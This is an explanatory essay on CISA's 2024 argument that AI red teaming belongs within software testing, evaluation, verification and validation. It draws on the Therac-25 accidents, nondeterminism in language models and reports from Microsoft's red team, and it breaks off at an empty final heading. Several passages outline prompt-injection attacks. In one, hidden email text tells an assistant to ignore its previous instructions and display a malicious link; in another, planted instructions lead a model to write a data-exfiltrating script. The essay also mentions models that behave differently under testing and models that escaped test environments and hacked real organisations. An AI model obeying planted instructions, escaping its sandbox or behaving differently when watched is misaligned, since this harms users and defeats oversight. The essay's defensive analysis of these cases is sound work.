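# CISA's 2024 argument that AI red teaming is part of software testing

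## The blog post and the testing terms it uses

AI developers, and outsiders whom they or governments bring in, test AI systems to find out how the systems fail and how people could misuse them. Much of this work is called AI red teaming, a term that came from military exercises by way of computer security. Practitioners disagree about how new the work is. Some think advanced AI behaves so differently from earlier software that testing it requires its own methods and institutions. Others say that AI is software, and that engineers have known how to test software for decades.

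The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as water systems and transport, and leads on the day-to-day cybersecurity of federal agencies. CISA published the blog post *AI Red Teaming* on 26 November 2024 (Baksh, 2024, *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*). It was written by Jonathan Spring, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, and Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic advisor. Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming is one part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI, and that AI TEVV is one part of software TEVV. They advise people who evaluate AI to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

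The blog post, written by two officials, is not binding and sets no deadline or test procedure. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix security problems, but it does so through formal directives. The post is still more than a private opinion, since CISA lists it among the key publications tied to its AI mission.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People often use the four terms interchangeably, but the argument depends on distinguishing them. Car braking software, an example Spring and Bawa also use, illustrates the differences. Suppose a carmaker's written requirement is that the automatic brake must stop the car within 40 metres from a speed of 100 kilometres an hour on dry asphalt.

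Testing is the narrowest activity. In its outline for a future standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes testing as measuring one or more defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, engineers might drive a car at a dummy obstacle at exactly 100 kilometres an hour, twenty times, and measure where it stops.

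Evaluation is the broadest term. It covers any documented way of judging how far the system meets a set of criteria, including the track runs, a review of the code, or interviews with drivers. NIST treats testing as one of many evaluation methods.

Verification is evaluation that compares the evidence with the written requirement. If the car stopped within 40 metres on every run, the software passes. NIST's security glossary, drawing on the quality-management standard ISO 9000, describes *verification* as objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements.

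Validation checks whether the brakes do what drivers need on real roads, which are sometimes wet, with worn tyres and drivers who follow the car in front too closely. The same software could stop the car in 38 metres on the dry track but let it slide through a junction in the rain. It would then pass verification and fail validation, because the requirement didn't cover wet roads. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the usual mnemonic in 1984, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

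As NIST explains in its 2025 outline, an engineer can verify a system from its specification alone, but validating it requires knowing who will use it and for what.

Official definitions don't always separate verification from validation this clearly. One definition in NIST's *validation* entry, from systems engineers, describes validation as checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is almost exactly what ISO 9000 means by verification. Under that definition, the November car would pass both checks. Spring and Bawa divide software TEVV into a test and evaluation process, verification, and validation, and leave the definitions to the standards cited in their footnotes.

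### What "red team" has meant

The "red" in red teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. Analysts at the RAND Corporation kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems as an enemy would. After the attacks of September 2001, such exercises spread through government and expanded to include physical break-ins and deceiving staff.

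Cybersecurity now has a settled official definition of *red team*. NIST defines it as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. The group aims to improve those defences by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security but use it for a different activity. Their red teamers mostly write prompts to get a model to produce something harmful or false, and they may not simulate an intruder. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. Under the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this work "most often", so an adversarial approach is typical but not required.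 The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House’s executive order* pointed out how much broader this is than the security meaning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, cites the definition as a source in its lexicon of AI terms.

Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming differently, as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Their definition is about who the testers are, whereas Biden's is mainly about how testers work and what they look for. Oddly, theirs excludes a developer's own team that spends months attacking the company's unreleased model, even though the 2023 order required NIST to write guidelines so that developers could conduct red-teaming tests. It would also count an outside laboratory that runs a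 fixed list of safety questions with no adversarial thinking. The cybersecurity definition, like Biden's, has no third-party condition, and many large companies employ their own red teams.

The two officials give no reason for the condition and do not apply it consistently. Their opening paragraph calls on developers to conduct rigorous safety and security testing, and near the end they list "red teaming" among CISA's security services, apparently in the ordinary cybersecurity sense. Loose drafting seems the most likely explanation, since CISA is itself an outside tester and may have described the work from its own perspective. NIST remarked in its 2025 outline that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and with those in other fields.

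### The two nested claims

The claim that AI red teaming is part of AI TEVV is the easier one to accept. Spring and Bawa cite Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme that began in May 2024, as an example of AI TEVV. Its lead, Reva Schwartz, said it would look "beyond the model and assess systems in context" (quoted in Help Net Security, *NIST unveils ARIA to evaluate and verify AI capabilities, impacts*, 2024). NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. Model testing confirms the abilities a developer claims, red teaming is meant to induce failures, and field testing examines what happens under regular use. Model testing resembles verification, field testing resembles validation, and red teaming provides further evidence.

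ARIA's pilot gives some idea of what each level contributes. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which testers tried out on television plots, meal plans and travel advice. These subjects were harmless stand-ins for real risks. For example, a chatbot that gives away the end of a series stands for one that leaks private or dangerous information. In the appendices, which NIST (2025) published with the report, scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 on pre-set prompts (among them a request for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better"), 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. For a travel application, red teamers produced the highest score, 2.88, while pre-set prompts produced only 0.72. These are example results from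 a small pilot, but they fit the claim well, because a red team alone would have missed the meal planner's highest score and pre-set prompts alone would have made the travel application look nearly faultless.

Majumdar and colleagues' view of red teaming is harder to reconcile with CISA's. They see it as a critical-thinking exercise that should start before there is a system to test, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. They also liken red teaming to acceptance testing, the trial a customer runs before taking delivery of software, so their view is fairly close to CISA's once a system exists. But on their account, either part of red teaming falls outside TEVV or TEVV must include the decision to start a project.

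Spring and Bawa's larger claim is that AI TEVV is part of software TEVV. They reason that AI systems are a type of software system, so approaches to AI TEVV "must fundamentally be a sub-component" of software TEVV. In support, they argue that ordinary software has also had safety risks, needed testing for validity and reliability, and behaved unpredictably.

Whether the claim follows from AI being software depends on what "software TEVV" means. If it means any evaluation of any software, the claim is true by definition but doesn't help an evaluator decide what to do. If it means the methods that software engineers have already developed, the claim is informative but doesn't follow, because a new kind of software might need a kind of test that nobody has devised yet. Spring and Bawa clearly intend the second meaning, because they want evaluators to draw on decades of experience, so they need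 the three arguments to support the claim.

The blog post also softens its claim. It says AI TEVV "must" come under software TEVV, but only "from a strategic and operational perspective", and it says to expect differences at the tactical level, such as in particular tools and benchmarks. Elsewhere it calls the two processes "quite similar", which is a weaker claim than saying one is part of the other. A reader could accept that evaluators of AI and of ordinary software should plan, document and report their work in much the same way, and still doubt that one set of methods contains the other.

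### The standards behind "software TEVV"

No single manual covers software TEVV, the larger field in which Spring and Bawa place AI testing. They acknowledge the lack of one in their footnotes, which cite several families of documents written for different purposes.

The oldest is the Rainbow Series, a set of US Defense Department publications on computer security from the 1980s, named for the colours of their covers. The best known, the Orange Book, defined graded security classes that government evaluators could use to rate computer systems. Spring and Bawa cite the series to support their statement that TEVV has improved software for more than four decades. The date is accurate, and an even earlier publication from NIST's predecessor, Cherniavsky's *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1981), supports it. But AI evaluation also has a long history. In *AI Test, Evaluation,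 Validation and Verification (TEVV)*, NIST traces its own AI evaluations to automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and counts hundreds since. The contrast between a mature software discipline and a new AI one therefore fits chatbots better than fingerprint matching.

The footnotes also cite NIST Special Publication 800-160, a guide to building secure systems of any kind. Its current edition, Ross, Winstead and McEvilley's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), is voluntary for organisations outside government. It supplements an international standard on the life cycle of systems and treats verification and validation as separate processes. A third process, "transition", comes between them and moves the system into the setting where people will use it. In the braking example, this is when the car moves from the track to the road.

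The guide takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, which covers quality management in general and is not specific to software. It refers to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 for testing, a series of standards that ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2013) describes as usable by any organisation for any form of software testing. Spring and Bawa concede that SP 800-160 is not presented as a TEVV manual, but argue that it defines the four processes and relates them to one another.

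They are right about that, and it helps their case that these documents define the terms loosely enough to cover any product, including a language model. But that breadth also limits what the documents can settle. The ISO 9000 definition of validation doesn't specify how many prompts an evaluator should try, or what counts as the intended use of a chatbot that will answer questions on anything. NIST has been trying to supply something more specific for AI, but progress has been slow. In late July 2026, its proposed standard on AI TEVV was still a draft outline on its project page. In August 2026, when NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for putting together assessments of AI systems, it was still asking the public how to define the four terms.

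### Washington in November 2024

Spring and Bawa's warning against parallel testing processes had an obvious audience, because several federal bodies were starting to test AI at once. Under Biden's order, NIST was drafting guidelines for evaluation and red teaming. In April it had announced a separate generative AI programme, the GenAI Challenge, and according to AFCEA it had scheduled a kickoff workshop for ARIA for 12 November. On 20 November, six days before the post appeared, the government announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the US AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's chair. The institute was a testing body within NIST, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The taskforce's founding members,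 including CISA, came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to test advanced models for dangers in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack and conventional military power.

CISA took on three kinds of work in this effort. Before a model's release, it would lend its expertise to TRAINS and help build evaluation methods and benchmarks that fit in with security testing. For systems already in use, it would offer federal agencies and other organisations the technical checks it already ran on ordinary software. These were scans for known vulnerabilities, reviews of system configuration, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission. Partners had already begun to ask for such tests on large language models, and CISA expected more requests. It would also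 work with NIST on standards for AI security testing, using its operational experience to keep them practical.

All three lean heavily towards security, and Spring and Bawa say that CISA's contribution primarily supports security evaluations. But their definition of AI red teaming also covers safety, and their conclusion covers all AI evaluation. CISA scans networks and attempts break-ins, so it knows first-hand how well software testing carries over to the security of an AI system. It has much less experience of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a question that TRAINS also took on.

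## CISA's three arguments and how well they hold

Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software, like AI, can endanger lives, fail on unfamiliar inputs, and produce different outputs from one run to the next. People often cite these traits as reasons AI needs its own kind of testing. Spring and Bawa are mostly right that ordinary software shares them, but it is harder to say whether it follows that the methods engineers developed for older software will also work for AI.

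### Safety risks and the Therac-25

The two officials cite the Therac-25 to show that software could kill long before people worried about chatbots. This radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if something was out of place. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this protection. Hospitals installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

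Spring and Bawa date the flaws and "several deaths" to 1986, which is slightly off but doesn't affect their argument. Two of the six accidents happened that year at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and both patients died of their overdoses within months. A third patient died in April 1987 of complications from an overdose in Yakima, Washington, though he already had terminal cancer.

In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that she had meant "e" for electrons, and moved the cursor up to correct it. The machine had already begun setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and the software checked for corrections only near the start. The operator typed fast and finished within the eight seconds, so the beam stayed at X-ray strength while another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition,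 because the result depends on the order in which two processes finish. Doctors had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) for the first Tyler patient. He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, and the screen showed an underdose.

The case supports the claim that ordinary software has had safety risks. It also supports Spring and Bawa's advice to learn from software engineering, because AECL ignored so much of that field's practice. The company's quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". In a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

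But better testing might not have been enough. Ed Miller of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that testers were unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. The 1987 Yakima accident came from a different flaw, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the software skip a safety check. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware that would stop the beam whatever the software did. The Therac-20 had the same bug that killed the Tyler patients, but in that machine the bug only blew fuses.

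That remedy worked because a simple device can measure the position of a turntable or the strength of a pulse, but no comparably simple device can determine whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. The Therac-25 shows that software was dangerous before today's AI, but AI may still be dangerous in ways that are harder to contain. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, CISA's partner in this work, includes an appendix on how AI risks differ from traditional software risks.

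### Validity, reliability and car brakes

An AI evaluator may worry that a model will do well on test data but fail on inputs that nobody anticipated. Spring and Bawa point out that engineers who design automated brakes have the same worry. A pedestrian may step out, or the road may be slick. The engineers can't test every combination of conditions, so they study how the car moves, estimate how likely various events are, and add a safety margin that reflects how bad a loss of control would be. They then test whether the real car behaves as they assumed. These steps don't depend on whether programmers wrote the software line by line or trained it on data.

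Much of it carries over to a model with a narrow job. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up accounts and recommends refunds. The company's refund policy is a written requirement, past complaints suggest what customers will ask, and the cost of a wrong refund indicates how much error the company can tolerate.

A general-purpose model is harder to treat this way. Stopping distance changes smoothly with speed, so if a car stops in time at 80 and at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can be fairly confident about 90. Nobody knows of a similar law connecting a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to a paraphrase. The number of possible prompts is also enormous. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Road conditions combine in countless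 ways too, but engineers know which physical quantities matter and can group the conditions accordingly.

Leveson's *The Therac-25* (2017) supports CISA's argument in one way and weakens it in another. Leveson argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, since the same code was harmless in one machine and lethal in the next. AI evaluators could well use that lesson, because developers supply the same model for many different products. But she also says that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, while nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. If she is right, the tradition that Spring and Bawa recommend is weakest at deciding what a system must and must not do, which is the hardest part of testing a general-purpose model.

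### Is software "fundamentally probabilistic"?

AI evaluators often run the same test many times because a model may answer differently each time. Spring and Bawa respond that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic", citing race conditions, a flaw in a web server and a theorem from mathematical logic. These examples illustrate three separate things: randomness, sensitivity to small changes, and the limits of proof.

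Race conditions are the best evidence for randomness. The Tyler fault appeared or disappeared depending on how fast someone typed, so it would have looked random to a tester who didn't know the cause. Language models' outputs vary by design. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one using a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same starting point. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model's output is fixed if the generator's state, the model, its input and the numerical environment are all fixed.

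Models often give different outputs for the same prompt even when the operator turns off the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to arithmetic. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can alter the last digit of a score and swap two tokens that were nearly tied. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who found that changes in server load were the main cause. Engineers can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable outputs, even with random draws switched on, but runs about 34 per cent slower on average.

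This supports CISA's argument better than the officials' own wording does. Other customers' traffic can change a model's answer much as typing speed changed the Therac-25's dose, and in both cases the tester may not see the cause. But the word "fundamentally" is too strong, because most of a language model's randomness comes from choices that engineers could reverse.

As an example of sensitivity, Spring and Bawa write that changing a few bytes of input can give an attacker total control of a machine, and that this happened in 2021 with NGINX, a popular web server. The official announcement, *nginx security advisory (CVE-2021-23017)* (Dounin, 2021), describes a less certain risk, in which an attacker could crash a worker process or "potentially" run their own code. A server was vulnerable only if its owner had turned on a particular setting and the attacker could forge replies from the system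 that translates website names into addresses.

The bug was deterministic. *Advisory X41-2021-002* (2021), by X41 D-Sec, the security firm that analysed it, describes a program that measured a name and set aside space for it, but sometimes set aside one byte too few. Two standard memory-checking tools always detected the error. They could do so because writing outside the allotted space is wrong in any program. A model's answer can also change completely when a user rewords a question, but no tool can recognise every bad answer in that way, because whether an answer is bad depends on who is asking and why.

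The third piece of evidence is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. Spring and Bawa take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of "any computer program in general ahead of time". People can still prove interesting things about some programs, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from that wording.

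No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "launch". If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any given program eventually stops. We would build a second program that runs the first with its output hidden and prints "launch" if the first stops. The checker's verdict on the second program would then reveal whether the first stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. It is still possible to prove that some particular programs will never print "launch", such as a one-line program that prints "hello" and stops.

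Spring, who co-wrote the post, had put the matter more carefully a year earlier in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023). That paper says that no general-purpose method exists, but that many tools are good at checking specific properties of specific kinds of system. For example, analysts have used such tools on the protocol that protects web traffic.

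*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models on the grounds that they are programs like any other. Fox (2024) disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral. Evaluators don't need to resolve this disagreement, because they are examining one particular model. The theorem also doesn't involve chance, since it applies to programs that do exactly the same thing every time.

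For both kinds of software, size is the more practical obstacle. Spring calculates that the number of possible states of an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. Nobody can check them all, just as nobody can try every prompt. Spring and Bawa could have based their argument on this, since testers of large programs have always had to judge a system from a tiny sample of what it could do.

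### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose each run has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of showing a fault. The chance of missing the fault in all of n runs is 0.999ⁿ, so a tester needs 2,995 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 runs the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 100 it is below 10 per cent.

The calculation is the same for a race condition and a language model, which supports CISA's argument. But it assumes that test runs resemble real use, and that assumption was badly wrong for the Therac-25. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. AECL's engineers then tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and reproduced it by practising until he could type the correction fast enough. For a slow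 typist the chance of triggering the fault was close to zero, so thousands more runs by slow typists would have revealed nothing.

Models raise the same difficulty in several forms. An evaluator who runs one prompt 2,995 times learns little about other prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results can change noticeably with the batch size or the number and type of chips, even without random sampling, and recommends multiple runs with random sampling where practical. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) partly address these problems with a way to break down the variation in benchmark scores by source and estimate how hard each question is.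 This makes better use of the test results, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

Attackers break the assumption altogether, because they look for the input that fails. Spring's 2023 paper considers a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs, that runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities. He concludes that it is unclear how many vulnerabilities anyone should then believe remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both, but that requires the catches to be independent, and program outputs are not. Leveson goes further and says that nobody can use probability to assess the specific software flaws that lead to serious losses. On that view, 2,995 clean runs are useful evidence about ordinary use but very weak evidence of safety.

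### Strategy, operations and tactics

Spring and Bawa allow for differences in tactics but not in strategy or operations, and never define these terms. In military usage, strategy concerns the overall aims, operations are the campaigns that serve those aims, and tactics are how units fight particular battles. In testing, strategy would cover what an organisation tests for and how much risk it will accept. Operations would cover scheduling, staffing, and how the results reach the people who decide on a release. Tactics would be the prompts, tools and benchmarks.

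On this reading the claim is plausible, because an organisation that tests a chatbot still has to set goals, assign testers, record failures and decide whether to release the product. However, the claim is hard to refute. If someone discovers that AI needs a new kind of test, a defender of the claim can call the test a new tool and therefore tactical. Spring and Bawa say that no difference is large enough to justify "a drastically different approach", but they don't say how large a difference would have to be.

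Spring's earlier work suggests a fairer standard, which is whether a technical finding changes the plan as well as the tools. In his 2023 paper, he argues that the number of undiscovered flaws in software should determine strategy. If few flaws remain, it makes sense to find and remove them all. He concludes that the number is practically unlimited, so he recommends distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. The FDA reasoned similarly when it decided that nobody could find every fault in the Therac-25's software and required hardware protection.

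A finding about AI would therefore count against CISA's claim if it changed what organisations should do with test results. Such a finding might concern how well faults can be repaired. The NGINX developers fixed their bug by correcting a miscount, and they announced the flaw and the repaired versions together. A developer who finds that a model gives dangerous answers has no such line of code to correct. Retraining may change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and a filter may miss a reworded question. If such repairs regularly failed or caused new faults, finding flaws and fixing them quickly would no longer work as a strategy for models, and that difference would be hard to call tactical.

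## What the position would change in evaluation practice

Spring and Bawa tell organisations that they can save time and money by testing AI through their existing software process instead of setting up a second one. They don't describe what an evaluator would then do differently. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, give a much fuller answer in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which doesn't cite the blog post. They argue that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge.

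The agreement with CISA is less independent than it looks. Several authors work at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which published Spring's earlier research on deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and they cite that research. Their claim is narrower than CISA's because it covers only red teaming, not the rest of TEVV. But they go further in wanting security teams to learn about AI, as well as AI teams to adopt security practices.

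Sinha and colleagues argue that a chatbot or self-driving car consists of one or more models surrounded by ordinary software, and that an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. Red teaming is meant to imitate an attacker, and a red team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, doesn't do that. They also expect cyber red teams to adapt to AI, as they already have to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

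CISA also considers the objection that AI and ordinary software are different in kind. It replies that even if they are, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers don't care which sort they use. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists several ways AI fails differently, including failures nobody predicted and failures nobody can explain afterwards. Attackers' indifference is a good reason to test the model and the software together, but it doesn't show that the same methods will find the flaws in both.

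### What each kind of red team leaves out

Sinha and colleagues take their main evidence from a systematic review that six of the seven had worked on. The reviewers compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned. In the pre-engagement stage, the team and its host agree on what to test. The team then scans for exposed machines and services, analyses them for weaknesses, and tries to exploit any it finds.

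All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages much better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

Such a clean split probably reflects how researchers write and sort papers as well as how red teams work. A laboratory that attacks a freely available model on its own computers has no host to negotiate with and no network to scan. The reviewers could easily have put a paper about a security team attacking an AI component with the AI papers. Sinha and colleagues report the counts without explaining how the reviewers chose or sorted the papers. The review is decent evidence that the two groups publish separately, but weaker evidence about what professional teams do. At least one large AI red team does scan and attack ordinary software.

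### Security practices in a model evaluation

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by Microsoft's red team, uses the example of an assistant that summarises a person's emails. An evaluator might test it with a long list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A cyber red team would first decide which attacker to imitate, a step called threat modelling. Here the attacker is a scammer, who sends the victim an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link. The scammer never types anything into the assistant, so even a very long list of user requests would miss the attack.

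Sinha and colleagues want evaluators to write down the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, based on evidence about real attackers. Evaluators should then focus on the attacks that are most likely and most damaging. This would change a lot of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Critics complain that jailbreak researchers often don't check whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

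Microsoft's experience suggests that threat modelling needs some adjustment for AI. For each test, its team records the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact, but that person need not be hostile. In one operation, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. A threat model limited to attackers would leave this test out. CISA's broader scheme can still include it, because validation covers how a system behaves with ordinary users.

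Once a cyber red team knows which attacker to imitate, it agrees rules of engagement with its host. For the email assistant, the rules might specify which version the testers will get, whether its safety filters will be on, and that testers may attack only dummy accounts. They would also cover whom to call if testers came across private data, when to stop, and when testers could publish. In return, the host would promise not to take legal action against anyone who kept to the rules. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect researchers who test in good faith, so an outsider who imitates a real attacker may break the terms of service.

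Rules for testing an AI agent also have to cover what the agent itself may do. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

If the testers got the hidden email to work, under coordinated vulnerability disclosure they would report the weakness privately to the company, allow time for a fix and then publish. Other companies' assistants may well have the same weakness, so somebody would have to tell those companies too. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which better coordination might have helped. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

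People who want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity disagree about who should pass on such reports. Majumdar and colleagues favour coordination centres for AI flaws that would send subscribers reports by subject. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues think separate centres for AI are a mistake, because software security already has institutions that do this job. Spring and Bawa don't discuss the question, but their warning against parallel processes is closer to Sinha and colleagues' view.

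The last of these imports is shared tools. Cyber red teams have Kali Linux and Metasploit, which collect many attack tools in one place and keep them working together. According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red-teaming tools are mostly research code that is often unmaintained and covers only the model. Microsoft's open-source PyRIT is more developed. A tester gives it an objective, and it can produce variations on a prompt, send them to the target and score the replies.

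Scoring is the weak point of automated testing. PyRIT can use one model to judge another's answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where Microsoft has had to bring in specialists. Better tools would make tests cheaper and easier to repeat, but they wouldn't replace that expertise.

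### An ordinary flaw in an AI product

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One product used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. The testers scanned the services behind the product, built and uploaded a malicious playlist file, and checked the replies for details of internal systems.

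This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery. The attacker can't reach a company's internal machines directly, but tricks a server that can into sending them a request. The product's developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment without network access. An evaluator who only wrote prompts for the model would have had no reason to look at FFmpeg, while a conventional penetration tester might well have found the flaw without knowing anything about AI.

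The case supports CISA's view that ordinary security testing belongs in the evaluation of an AI product, but one case chosen as an illustration can't show how common such flaws are. Another Microsoft operation is a better argument for merging the teams. The testers first used prompts in a language with little online text to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and the script extracted private user data when it ran. The attack needed expertise in both manipulating models and exploiting software functions.

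Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe how harmful answers are harder to assess than ordinary security flaws, which merging the teams wouldn't change. Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a prompt produces an answer that seems harmful, they may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. They may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Security practice therefore helps most with the parts of an AI product that resemble what security teams already test.

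### Red teaming beyond the finished product

Majumdar and colleagues are the clearest example of researchers who cite the blog post and build on it. They accept that AI red teaming is a subset of AI TEVV, and they write that AI TEVV must be "grounded in" software TEVV while allowing for the particular characteristics of AI. This second claim is weaker than CISA's claim that AI TEVV is a component of software TEVV. It is also easier to defend, because AI TEVV can build on software TEVV and still need its own methods.

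They ask for much more than CISA does. They want red teams to work at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the design stage, a red team might ask whether people will rely too heavily on the email assistant. At retirement, it might ask what will happen to the stored emails and whether the replacement will handle everything the old system did. Managers, lawyers and risk staff would take part as well as engineers. The team would also consider slow effects on society, such as changes in people's jobs, which no test of the finished product could measure.

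Much of this is closer to an organisation's general planning than to software testing. Majumdar and colleagues admit that borrowing from cybersecurity "assumes transferability that may not hold", because AI behaves probabilistically and depends heavily on its social setting. Spring and Bawa treat probabilistic behaviour as something AI shares with all software, so Majumdar and colleagues, who cite them, are less confident on this point.

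Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, also put AI red teaming inside TEVV, calling it "a dynamic new discipline", but they cite a 2023 Microsoft blog post and don't mention CISA. One of them, Reva Schwartz, led NIST's ARIA programme. Their paper suggests that people who run these exercises accept CISA's smaller claim, that red teaming is part of AI TEVV, but it gives no sign that CISA persuaded them. It takes no position on the larger claim, that AI TEVV belongs to software TEVV. Calling the discipline new also fits awkwardly with Spring and Bawa, who headed their conclusion "New, but the Same".

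Kennedy and colleagues also have a different idea of who should be on a red team. They want people from many backgrounds because a developer's own staff may overlook harms that users would recognise. Even a skilled professional cyber red team could overlook them too. For an exercise with the ARIA pilot in late 2024, the organisers accepted any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. For a second exercise, at a security conference that October, they chose the team from the 30 highest scorers.

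### What standards bodies have adopted

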